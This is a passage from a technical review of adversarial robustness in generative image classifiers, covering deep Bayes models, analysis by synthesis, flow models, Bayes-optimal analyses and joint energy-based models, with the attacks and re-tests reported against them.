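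They next compared the four terms of the score. Only log p(y|z), the log-probability of the label given z, differed much between the true class and the others. So although GBZ is formally generative, it classified much like a discriminative network with a stochastic middle layer. The encoder mapped the image to z, and another network predicted the label from z. The decoder's ability to reproduce the image was the reason to expect robustness, but it hardly affected the predicted label.

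Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the label prediction alone. They used a form of EOT, taking 100 latent draws instead of 10 while making the adversarial examples. These examples reduced the accuracy of the original ten-draw classifier to below 5% on both MNIST (ε = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255).

Li and colleagues had also proposed detectors, and the best of them rejected an image if its class probabilities were unlike the average for the predicted class. It caught only 20% of the successful attacks on MNIST and 10% of those on CIFAR-10, even though the attack made no attempt to avoid it. On CIFAR-10 Tramèr and colleagues then fooled classifier and detector together with a simpler attack, feature matching. For a real image x_t of another class, it looks for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

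‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖²

where Φ(x) stands for the VGG16 features of x. Everything after Φ sees only the features, so if they match those of a real frog, the classifier outputs "frog" and the detector has nothing unusual to detect. The attack succeeded every time. It is the weakness that Li and colleagues had described for this model themselves.

On MNIST, where there is no VGG16 to exploit, each adversarial example had about a 90% chance of fooling both the classifier and the detector. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the classifier's randomness caused the remaining failures. When they fixed the random draws, which did not change the clean accuracy, the attack succeeded on every image.

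### Why the check had not caught this

The check compared attacks with one another, so it could show that PGD was stronger than SPSA but not that PGD was a strong attack. Both attacks targeted the complete score, including all four parts and all the randomness. If that score is a poor target, both will fail, even if one comes closer to succeeding.

SPSA was also badly suited to a classifier with random scores. It divides the difference between two scores by the distance between the two images, which was 0.02 per pixel here, so it multiplies any random variation in the scores by 50. If the classifier draws new latent vectors for each query, much of what SPSA measures is noise. On CIFAR-binary, SPSA changed the label of fewer than one image in twenty. The comparison with PGD included only the four generative models, so it did not show whether the same SPSA settings would have worked against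 an undefended network.

The transfer attack used adversarial examples made on an ordinary convolutional network. In another experiment, Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer fairly well between generative classifiers but poorly between generative and discriminative ones. The attack would therefore be expected to do little harm to GBZ whether or not its gradients were masked, which makes it a poor test for masking.

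The original results already contained signs that some attacks were failing. MIM had brought GBZ down to 5.6% on MNIST, close to what the re-test achieved. Li and colleagues also designed a version of PGD that accounts for the random draws, which lowered GBZ's accuracy at ε = 0.2 from 57.4% to 35.5%. Tramèr and colleagues also noted that even unreasonably large perturbations had not brought accuracy to zero. For GBZ on VGG16 features, doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered accuracy under MIM only from 24.1% to 22.6%. At ε = 0.2 an attacker can change every pixel by a fifth of its range, so the attack was almost certainly failing. This was also the model for which Li and colleagues reported no masking check.

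The re-test covered only GBZ, and the CIFAR-binary results have had no independent re-test. GFY and GBY may hold up better because they have no network that predicts the label from z, so the same shortcut does not exist for them. But MIM alone had reduced GFY to 6.8% and GBY to 1.5% on MNIST, so they had little robustness there. A test by Li and colleagues also gives reason to doubt the CIFAR-binary results. When they attacked both the classifier and the detector at ε = 0.1, GBY kept about 30% accuracy, and the detector based on log p(x, y) caught only about 1% of the successful attacks. They conjectured that the attack had found a "hole", a region with no real images to which the model assigns high probability.

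### Analysis by synthesis

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced analysis by synthesis (ABS), a classifier that uses reconstruction quality to decide the label. ABS has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit, trained only on images of that digit. It corresponds to GFY in the naming scheme of Li and colleagues.

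An encoder is a neural network, and an attacker can fool it like any other. ABS therefore uses its encoders only in training. To classify an image, it searches for the best z directly. For each digit it tries 8,000 random latent vectors, takes the best one, and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. Leaving out a constant, the score of class c is

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − D(z) ]

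where G_c is the decoder for class c, σ² is the variance that the model assumes for the pixels, and D(z) is a penalty on unusual values of z. Apart from the penalty, ABS asks which class can produce an image closest to x. The linear network trained only on the backward loss had one template per digit, its mean image. ABS has a template for every z, so it can match a slanted 7 with a slanted 7.

Schott and colleagues also changed the softmax so that the classifier's confidence depends partly on how well an image fits any class at all, information that Bayes' rule drops. They scaled the scores, exponentiated them and added a small constant η to each before dividing by the total. If an image fits no class, all the exponentials are tiny compared with η, so every class gets about the same probability. They then adjusted random noise until a classifier gave a chosen digit a probability of 0.9.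 An ordinary network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues both reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, but ABS made no confident predictions on images so far from real digits.

### How far an image must move

Because the score depends on distances, Schott and colleagues could derive a lower bound on the L2 perturbation that changes a label. The idea is easiest to see without the penalty D(z). Let r be the distance from the image to the closest image that the true class can produce, and d_c the corresponding distance for a wrong class c. A perturbation of length ε can increase r by at most ε and reduce d_c by at most ε. The label therefore cannot change from the true class to c as long as

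r + ε < d_c − ε, or ε < (d_c − r) / 2.

If the nearest 7 is 3 units away and the nearest 1 is 5 units away, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1 unit to change its label from 7 to 1.

With the penalty included, the bound averaged 0.690 over the MNIST test images. An earlier method by Hein and Andriushchenko had guaranteed an average of 0.48 at a similar clean accuracy. The ABS bound is not strictly guaranteed, because it requires the true value of d_c, and the search could miss the closest image and so overestimate both d_c and the bound. Schott and colleagues argue that their estimate is very close, since z has few dimensions and the search starts from many points.

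### Three norms

Schott and colleagues attacked ABS under the L2 and L-infinity norms and also under L0, which counts how many pixels the attacker changes. They tested a second version as well, Binary ABS, which first turns every pixel black or white. The table shows accuracy in per cent when an image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails:

| Classifier | Clean | L2, ε = 1.5 | L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
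|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, binary input | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 53 | 22 | 34 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

The adversarially trained network is the most robust in the norm it was trained for and the least robust in L0, where it does worse than an ordinary network. ABS is the most robust in L2 by a wide margin, although it was trained without adversarial examples, but it has almost no protection in L-infinity at ε = 0.3. This could be expected of a distance-based classifier, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image by up to 8.4 in L2, far beyond the range in which ABS is robust.

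Binary ABS keeps 77% accuracy under L-infinity attacks with ε = 0.3, but most of that probably comes from the binary input, since an ordinary network with the same input keeps 64%. This confirms that an ε of 0.3 is an undemanding test on MNIST. The binary input also reduces robustness in L2, where Binary ABS keeps only 39%. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Binary ABS cannot be used on colour images.

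The result also depends on the bound. Half of the test images needed an L-infinity change of more than 0.44 to fool Binary ABS, compared with 0.34 for adversarial training. Binary ABS would have been clearly ahead at ε = 0.35.

### The attack designed for ABS

Attacks on ABS cannot simply use backpropagation, because computing the score involves a search for z. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give their model an unfair advantage. They used attacks that need only labels or scores, and they designed one, Latent Descent, for the model's structure. It finds the most likely wrong class, takes that class's best reconstruction of the current image, and moves the image 1% of the way towards it. It repeats this until the label changes and then shrinks the perturbation as far as it can.

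The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted labels, was stronger against ABS than Latent Descent. In L2 at ε = 1.5, ABS kept 83% accuracy under the Boundary Attack, 85% under Latent Descent and 80% under all attacks together. The gap between Latent Descent and all attacks together was much larger for Binary ABS, which kept 97% and 39% accuracy respectively.

A better gradient attack may be possible, because the score has a simple gradient even though it involves a search. If the search finds the best latent vector z_c, a small change of the image affects the score only through the distance term, and

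∇ₓ ℓ_c(x) = (G_c(z_c) − x) / σ²

To raise the score of a wrong class c relative to the true class y, the attacker should therefore move the image along G_c(z_c) − G_y(z_y), the difference between the two reconstructions. Each step needs a new search for z but no derivative through the search. Schott and colleagues approximated gradients numerically, one pixel at a time, which takes hundreds of classifications per step and is less accurate if the search returns slightly different results each time. PGD with the formula above would be a natural re-test. It could lower the 80% figure in L2, though the lower bound limits how small the successful perturbations can be.

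Tramèr and colleagues left readers to test whether their attacks on deep Bayes also work on ABS. No later attack designed for ABS seems to have been published.

### Harder images

ABS does not scale well. It needs one autoencoder per class and a long search for every image, and in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was only 54%. In 2020 Ju and Wagner extended it to harder images in a model called E-ABS, which also seems not to have been independently re-tested.

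A doctoral thesis from Berkeley, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, works on the same problem and identifies two obstacles. One is that a better generator can make the classifier worse, because a powerful generator can produce images unlike any it was trained on. If the decoder for the digit 3 can also draw a good 8, then an 8 is close to an image that the decoder can produce, so d_c is small and a small perturbation is enough to change the label. The thesis reports a remedy that, with other changes, extended robust generative classification from simple digits to structured colour images.

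The other obstacle is the measure of similarity. According to the thesis, the choice of measure is critical on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a new measure significantly improved generative classifiers. Li and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion about pixel distances and used VGG16 features instead. However, using features from a discriminative network also makes the classifier vulnerable to that network's adversarial examples, as the feature-matching attack showed.

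Researchers still put generative classifiers on top of discriminative networks. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (2024) does this with a latent-variable classifier and a pre-trained network, and reports better white-box robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The feature-matching attack is the obvious test for this model, because an attacker who can match the features of another class does not need to defeat the generative classifier.

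## What theory allows, and a test with flow models

The theoretical case for generative classifiers assumes that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and that a good model of the data gives such points a low likelihood. A classifier that uses the likelihood will therefore either keep the right label or reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues got past the detectors that Li and colleagues had built on this reasoning, but that failure might only mean that the model of the data was poor. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) showed that the conclusion can be false even for an almost perfect model.

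### Where adversarial examples lie

The first step depends on the classifier as well as the data. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), an optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space, and can have them only in the gaps if they don't. A classifier that makes mistakes on real data can also have adversarial examples among realistic inputs. Every practical image classifier makes such mistakes, so both kinds are possible.

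Measuring how common each kind is requires knowing the manifold, and nobody knows it for real photographs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoided the problem by training GANs on MNIST and ImageNet and treating the generated images as the data. An attacker who has to stay on the manifold can then change only the generator's latent vector. Adversarially trained classifiers kept much higher accuracy under this attack than under ordinary PGD with the same L2 bound, so most of the successful PGD attacks seem to have needed points off the manifold. However, the on-manifold search may have missed some examples because it is a hard optimisation problem.

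The first step is therefore roughly right, with exceptions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues that found adversarial examples on the manifold, and concludes that leaving the manifold can't fully explain them.

### Attacks on the likelihood itself

Variational autoencoders only give estimates of the likelihood, so they are awkward for testing the second step. A flow model gives the exact value. It is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a latent vector with as many entries as the image has pixel values. Training makes these vectors follow a simple distribution p_z, usually a Gaussian. The log-likelihood of an image is

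log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x.

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked the likelihood directly. They used Glow, a flow model, trained on CIFAR-10, and scored images by negative log-likelihood, so a lower score means a more probable image. A photograph of a frog scored 1.6, but after a change of at most 8/255 per pixel it scored 150. They also adjusted an image of random noise until it scored 4.2. A detector with a threshold between 4.2 and 150 would accept the noise and reject the altered photograph, which still looks like a frog.

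A Gaussian model shows why the likelihood is so sensitive. If the data have variance λ in some direction, moving a distance ε from the mean in that direction lowers the log-likelihood by ε²/(2λ). The drop is steepest in the direction where the data vary least, which leads off the manifold. A detector needs this sensitivity, but an attacker can look for a direction in which the likelihood does not drop. Pope and colleagues also analysed adversarial training for a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. The training leaves the mean unchanged and increases the variance, which makes the model more robust but lowers the likelihood of clean images.

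### A nearly perfect model that fails

The two-sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues does not show whether a good density model would detect attacks. A point on the sphere can be equally probable before and after an attack, but a trained model might still give the attacked point a low likelihood under both classes and reject it. The spheres also don't overlap, so a model that mislabels any region of them gives probability to combinations of point and label that never occur. By one standard measure, that model is infinitely far from the true distribution. Fetaya and colleagues wanted an example in which the model is close to the true distribution by every such measure.

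Let U(a, b) be the uniform distribution over all points in d dimensions whose distance from the origin is between a and b. U(0, 1) is a solid ball, and U(1, 1 + Δ) is a thin shell around it. Two equally common classes have the densities

p(x|0) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1 + Δ)

p(x|1) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3)

Both λ₁ and λ₂ are tiny, and λ₁ is much larger than λ₂. Almost all of class 0 lies in the thin shell and almost all of class 1 in a distant one. The few points inside the ball nearly all belong to class 0. The model q is exactly right about class 1, but for class 0 it merges the ball and the thin shell:

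q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ), q(x|1) = p(x|1)

In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. The merged ball therefore puts only (1 + Δ)⁻ᵈ of class 0 within radius 1, while the true share is λ₁. With d = 784, as on MNIST, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁹, the model's share is 3.5 × 10⁻³³. Within radius 1, the true probability of class 0 is 0.99999, but the model's is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴, so it labels that whole region as class 1 with near certainty.

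An attacker can take a class 0 image from the thin shell, which the model labels correctly, and move it inwards by at most 0.1 into the ball. Its true class is still 0, but the model now outputs 1. This works for nearly every class 0 image, and so for almost half of all images, though the formal proposition guarantees only more than a third. The attack also raises the model's likelihood for the image by a factor of about 3 × 10²³, so a detector that looks for low likelihoods will accept it.

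Yet the model fits the data very well by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With these numbers, the divergence is about 0.003 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the data to the model and 0.00005 nats in the other direction. KL divergence weights each error by how often it occurs, and only 0.005% of the data lie in the ball. But almost half of the data lie within 0.1 of the ball. Fetaya and colleagues proved that both divergences can be arbitrarily small if d is large enough, so a small divergence cannot guarantee robustness.

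The example doesn't show that real images have this arrangement. It also depends on Fetaya and colleagues' definition of undetected, which requires only that the attacked image be at least as likely as the median image. A detector that also rejected unusually high likelihoods would catch the attack, because the ball has the highest density anywhere and contains almost no data.

### What a correct label is worth

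Their second argument concerns training. The usual objective for a model of images x and labels y splits into two terms:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

If a model assigns equal probability to each of C classes whatever the image, the second term is log C, which for ten classes is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. The first term is far larger: the CIFAR-10 models of Fetaya and colleagues needed about 3.5 bits per pixel value, or 10,752 bits for the whole image. Going from uniform guesses to perfect label predictions would therefore improve the objective by about 0.03%.

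Models trained on likelihood alone did make little use of the labels. The flow model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, classified 25.5% correctly.

Even a confident classifier has a problem with detection. To give the correct class a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough for that class's log-likelihood to exceed every other by

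log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

For ten classes and δ = 0.00001, the gap is 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats. (Fetaya and colleagues give about 6, which is the same gap in base-10 logarithms.) Image log-likelihoods are in the thousands and vary by much more than 13.8 nats. An image of a cat with the label "dog" is therefore not noticeably less likely than other images with correct labels, and the histograms for the two test sets confirm this. An attacker also has to overcome only this small gap.

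One remedy is to give the label term more weight. When Fetaya and colleagues divided the image term by the number of pixel values, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 83.2%, and the bits needed per pixel value rose from 3.47 to 3.54. A "split" version, in which only a few latent entries encode the label, reached 84.0% at 3.53 bits. On MNIST, the reweighted version reached 99.0% accuracy and the split version 99.3%.

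Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained flows on ImageNet with different weights on the labels. The lowest weight gave 67.3% accuracy at 4.34 bits per pixel value, and a weight 32 times as large gave 76.2% at 22.68 bits. For comparison, a flow trained without labels needed 2.59 bits, and an ordinary network of similar design reached 77.4% accuracy. The flow came close to that accuracy only by becoming a poor model of the images, and the argument for robustness requires a model that is good at both classifying images and modelling them.

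Generative classifiers can be accurate, however. Those in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* were significantly more accurate than discriminative ones on ordinary test images for three of the five datasets. These results involved no attacker, so they leave the question of the small gap open.

### Flow classifiers under attack

Fetaya and colleagues combined their flow classifiers with a detector that rejects any image above 1.4 bits per pixel value on MNIST or 4.0 on CIFAR-10. The detector accepts all the MNIST test images but only 78.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

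They used two attacks. The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner follows gradients, and they added a penalty for exceeding the detector's threshold. The Boundary Attack needs only labels. It starts from an image that already has the label the attacker wants and moves it towards the original while keeping that label. To include the detector in this attack, they treated "rejected" as an additional class. The Boundary Attack normally starts from random noise, but the detector rejects noise, so they started from a real image of the target class.

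The table shows the percentage of attacks that changed the label without detection, within an L2 distance of 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 (0.13) on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset and attack | Aimed at classifier only: reweighted | Split | Aimed at classifier and detector: reweighted | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 1 | 17 | 14 |
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 43 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
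| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 67 | 72 | 100 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack succeeded every time when it took the detector into account, even though the perturbation bound was about a quarter of the usual 0.5 and the detector was strict enough to reject a fifth of real images. The same models would have seemed very robust if tested only with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues reported similar robustness to that attack on images of airplanes and frogs but had not tried the Boundary Attack.

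The MNIST models that Fetaya and colleagues describe as robust do have undetected adversarial examples. In the same table, the Boundary Attack produced them in 36% and 43% of cases when it ignored the detector. Those images would also count as successes for the joint Boundary Attack, so its score of zero means that the search failed to find examples that exist. It probably failed because it starts from one real digit and has to move towards another without ever leaving the region that the detector accepts.

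To examine that region, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes, x_α = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀, and tracked the likelihood as α went from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the likelihood fell sharply in between, and every blend stayed within the detector's threshold for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs, and the detector accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, including a half-transparent frog over an airplane. An attacker can therefore move from one class to the other without passing through a region of low likelihood.

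The ImageNet results of Mackowiak and colleagues are similar in one respect. Their flow classifier was not immune to attacks, although it could detect them with a test that rejects both unusually low and unusually high likelihoods. The form of the model suggests why the labels are vulnerable. Each class y has a Gaussian with variance 1 around its own mean μ_y in the latent space, and all classes share the network f. The determinant is then the same for every class and cancels when the classifier compares classes a and b:

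log q(x|a) − log q(x|b) = ½‖f(x) − μ_b‖² − ½‖f(x) − μ_a‖²

So the label depends only on which mean is nearest to f(x), and its robustness depends on how far f(x) moves when x changes slightly. Likelihood training does not limit that movement, and the determinant term even favors stretching the space around training images. The latent-variable model GBZ had a similar weakness because its labels also depended mainly on a network's encoding of the image.

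### Digits on photographs

CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST both to classify and to generate, so comparing the two does not show which difficulty causes the failure. To separate these difficulties, Fetaya and colleagues made a new dataset by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, blurred to different degrees. The digit's pixels are unchanged, so classification should remain easy, but the model must also account for a background that is unrelated to the label.

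| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Bits per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99 | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99 | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98 | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84 | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends of two images showed the same failure as on CIFAR-10. The cause therefore seems to be how much images within a class vary in ways the label does not explain. On plain MNIST, the label predicts most pixels, as the class means in the linear bidirectional network illustrate, but the label "cat" does not predict the pose, lighting or background of a photograph. This is a reason to distrust any MNIST-only robustness result for a generative classifier. The test used blended images rather than attacks, so it supports this explanation but does not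 show how many adversarial examples each version has.

### When the best possible classifier is vulnerable

All these models approximate the true densities, so a generative classifier that used the true ones might still be robust. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, showed that its robustness would depend on the data.

To get realistic images with known densities, they modelled faces and digits with mixtures of factor analysers, which represent a curved manifold as many flat pieces with a little noise around each. They trained a separate model for each class and used only new images drawn from these models. This produced twelve tasks with faces, such as smiling or not smiling, and three with pairs of digits. Bayes' rule with the known densities gives the optimal classifier, which had an accuracy close to 100%.

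If the pieces have the same spread and the noise around them has the same small variance in both classes, the optimal classifier in effect assigns an image to the nearest piece. An attacker must then move almost any image by at least half the smallest distance between pieces of different classes, regardless of the number of dimensions. The lower bound for analysis by synthesis (ABS) comes from the same reasoning.

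The result reverses if the variances differ strongly. Suppose one pixel has the same mean in two classes but a standard deviation of 0.01 in class A and 0.1 in class B. When the pixel is at its mean in an image of class A, it favours A by log 10, or 2.3 nats. If the attacker changes it by 0.1, its log-density falls by 50 under A and by 0.5 under B, so it now favours B by 47.2 nats. That would outweigh a lead of 13.8 nats for A from the rest of the image. Richardson and Weiss proved that, as the smaller variance approaches zero, almost every image of the class comes arbitrarily close to the optimal decision boundary.

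One can argue that the classifier is right to change its answer, because the changed image is more probable under B. Richardson and Weiss count every change of prediction under a small perturbation as a successful attack, because a person would see no difference. The textbook's definition instead compares the prediction with the true label. Whether an optimal classifier has made a mistake here depends on which definition is used, but a user who sees the same face relabelled would probably agree with Richardson and Weiss.

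In experiments on classifying faces as male or female, fooling the optimal classifier required an average L2 change of 0.9 when the variances were unequal and 3.3 when they were equal. Changes below 1.5 were almost invisible, while those around 3 visibly altered the face.

They then trained ordinary convolutional networks on all fifteen datasets with equal variances, where a robust and accurate classifier exists. The networks were all accurate but vulnerable. For smiling faces, the average change needed to fool the network was 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the optimal classifier. Using wider or deeper networks or up to a million training images didn't help. For a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, an older method that compares an image with training images by distance, the figure was 2.23 after training on the same data. This method was also more robust than the convolutional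 network on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, although its clean accuracy was 7% lower on average.

These experiments are the best theoretical support for generative classifiers, because knowing the densities gave a large advantage over discriminative training. But the advantage requires the right densities and similar variances in the classes. ABS assumes the same pixel variance for every digit, whether or not the data have this symmetry. Part of its L2 robustness may come from this crude model of handwriting, and a model with more accurate variances for each digit might be less robust.

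### Limits for any classifier

Some theorists have argued that no classifier could be robust, because in high dimensions even a small set of errors lies close to most of the data. If so, generative training could not help much. Zhang and colleagues calculated how strong this limit is for image-like data. Suppose that each class has its own generator, which turns Gaussian random vectors into images, and that a step of length 1 in the latent space changes the image by at most L. If a classifier has an error rate of at least α on every class, its robust accuracy under an L2 bound of ε is at most

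1 + δ − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and δ is a small allowance for places where the limit L does not hold. With α = 5% and ε = L, robust accuracy could not exceed about 74%. The actual generators had much larger values of L, between 7.8 and 10.3 for the digits 0 to 4, so the usual perturbations cost little in theory. The table compares the bound with the best adversarially trained classifier at each ε, in per cent:

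| Generated dataset | | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Best classifier | 94.8 | 83.5 | 58.9 |
| | Bound | 98.2 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Best classifier | 68.5 | 49.1 | 27.8 |
| | Bound | 83.5 | 81.8 | 80.0 |

The bound is far above what the classifiers achieved, so it does not explain their vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues estimated L by sampling, which underestimates it, but a larger L would only raise the bound. A more serious concern is that the true limit might be well below the bound. The results of the on-manifold attacks are some evidence against this. Correcting a classifier's labels everywhere off the manifold would leave only its on-manifold errors, so its accuracy under on-manifold attacks is achievable in principle. That accuracy was much closer to the bound, especially on the ImageNet classes.

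*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that real images violate the assumptions of the impossibility theorems, because each class occupies a small region of the input space. Even so, attacks became less visible as resolution increased. On one dataset, the mean squared change needed for an untargeted attack fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at a resolution of 64 to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400. It is still unclear whether this is due to geometry, the data or the networks.

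*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) compares adversarial training with the optimal classifier for two classes. If the optimal boundary is regular enough and the densities meet certain conditions, the classifier that adversarial training is meant to find lies close to the optimal one, at a distance that ε controls and does not grow with dimension. So for small ε and unlimited data, adversarial training and a perfect generative classifier would produce nearly the same boundary. Any advantage of generative training would have to come from reaching the optimal boundary with limited data or for larger ε.

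### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

The 2018 bidirectional study claimed improvements against both white noise and attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how the two are related. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that a linear classifier gets wrong. The L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then exactly

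d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away from the original, 24 times as far. For the nearest error to be more than 0.5 away, the usual bound, the error rate in noise would have to be below about 3 in 10 million, which a test with a few thousand noisy images could not confirm.

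Neural networks are not linear, but the formula roughly predicted the distances that Ford and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They also prove that, for any classifier, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) when μ is below one half. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that a flat boundary keeps a given amount of error as far as possible from the other points. The theorem covers only attacks that start from noisy images, so for clean images the link has been observed but not proved.

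Training results also support a link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. On CIFAR-10 images with shot noise, adversarial training raised accuracy from 59.3% to 82.8%. Training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to attacks, unlike the noise training that Goodfellow and colleagues had tried on MNIST. The link does not extend to every kind of corruption, since adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with severely altered contrast.

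Good accuracy in noise still does not imply adversarial robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses linear classifiers that need not withstand a fixed share of the possible perturbations, however small that share is. In d dimensions, the best such classifier is within about 1/√d of the best clean performance. If it has to withstand every perturbation, the gap no longer shrinks as d grows. A training method could make a classifier resist nearly all random perturbations with almost no loss of clean performance, without making it more robust to adversarial ones.

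Ford and colleagues suggest testing new defences on noisy images. Several published ImageNet defences that relied on masked gradients did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise, so this test would have raised doubts about them. It also raises doubts about the 2018 networks, because bidirectional training lowered accuracy on noisy images in seven of the eight published cases.

MNIST is an exception, however. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small L-infinity changes, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to treat pixels as either black or white, which makes its behaviour far from linear. The best hybrid adversarial network may have done something similar, in which case its poor results in noise would not rule out real robustness within ε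 = 0.3. This explanation does not apply to the CIFAR-10 networks.

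## Joint energy-based models, with and without adversarial training

Flow models give exact likelihoods, but they need invertible networks, and Fetaya and colleagues' best flow classifier labelled only 84% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary classifier instead, giving up exact likelihoods. They trained its output scores to model the distribution of images as well as their labels, and called this a joint energy-based model (JEM).

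### The energy in an ordinary classifier

An energy-based model gives every input x a number E(x), its energy, and defines the probability density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

so a low energy means a probable image. Z is the constant that makes the density add up to 1 over all possible images. Nobody can compute it for images of realistic size, so the model can tell how much more probable one image is than another but not how probable either is.

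A classifier has one score f_y(x) for each class y. Adding the same number to all the scores changes no softmax probability, and a JEM uses this spare freedom to store the density. It sets the energy of an image together with a label to E(x, y) = −f_y(x). Summing the probabilities over all labels then gives the energy of the image alone, which is minus the log-sum-exp of the scores:

E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

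Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the usual softmax.

If a model gives an image scores of 5, 2 and 1 for three classes, the image's energy is −5.07 and the first class has a probability of 0.94. Adding 3 to every score lowers the energy to −8.07, which makes the image about 20 times as probable, but the first class's probability stays at 0.94.

This freedom also limits how much training on the density can improve robustness. In principle, a network could model p(x) perfectly by adding the right number to all its scores for each image, which would leave every predicted label unchanged, including the wrong ones. Training on the density can therefore make the predicted labels more robust only indirectly, through the weights that the two tasks share. The bidirectional networks of 2018 relied on the same indirect effect.

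### Training by Langevin sampling

As with the flow classifiers, the joint log-likelihood splits into log p(y|x), which ordinary cross-entropy training maximises, and log p(x). The second term contains the unknown Z, but its gradient with respect to the weights θ does not:

∇_θ log p(x) = E_{x′∼p}[ ∇_θ E(x′) ] − ∇_θ E(x)

Following this gradient lowers the energy of the training image x and raises the energy of images x′ drawn from the model's own distribution. If that distribution matches the distribution of real images, the two effects cancel on average.

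Drawing x′ is the hard part. Grathwohl and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise and repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − (α/2) ∇ₓE(xᵢ) + noise

where α is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance α. The gradient moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise keeps all the samples from ending up in the same place. In practice, researchers run few steps and choose the size of the noise separately from α. This makes training faster, but the samples no longer follow the model's distribution exactly. Grathwohl and colleagues also continued from stored samples instead of starting afresh each time, which cut the computation by a factor of ten and made training less stable.

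Joint energy-based models split the log-likelihood log p(x, y) into log p(x) and a classification term, log p(y|x). The classification term needs no sampling, so errors in the samples do not distort it. Training the same model on log p(x|y) instead reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.9% to 30.1%.

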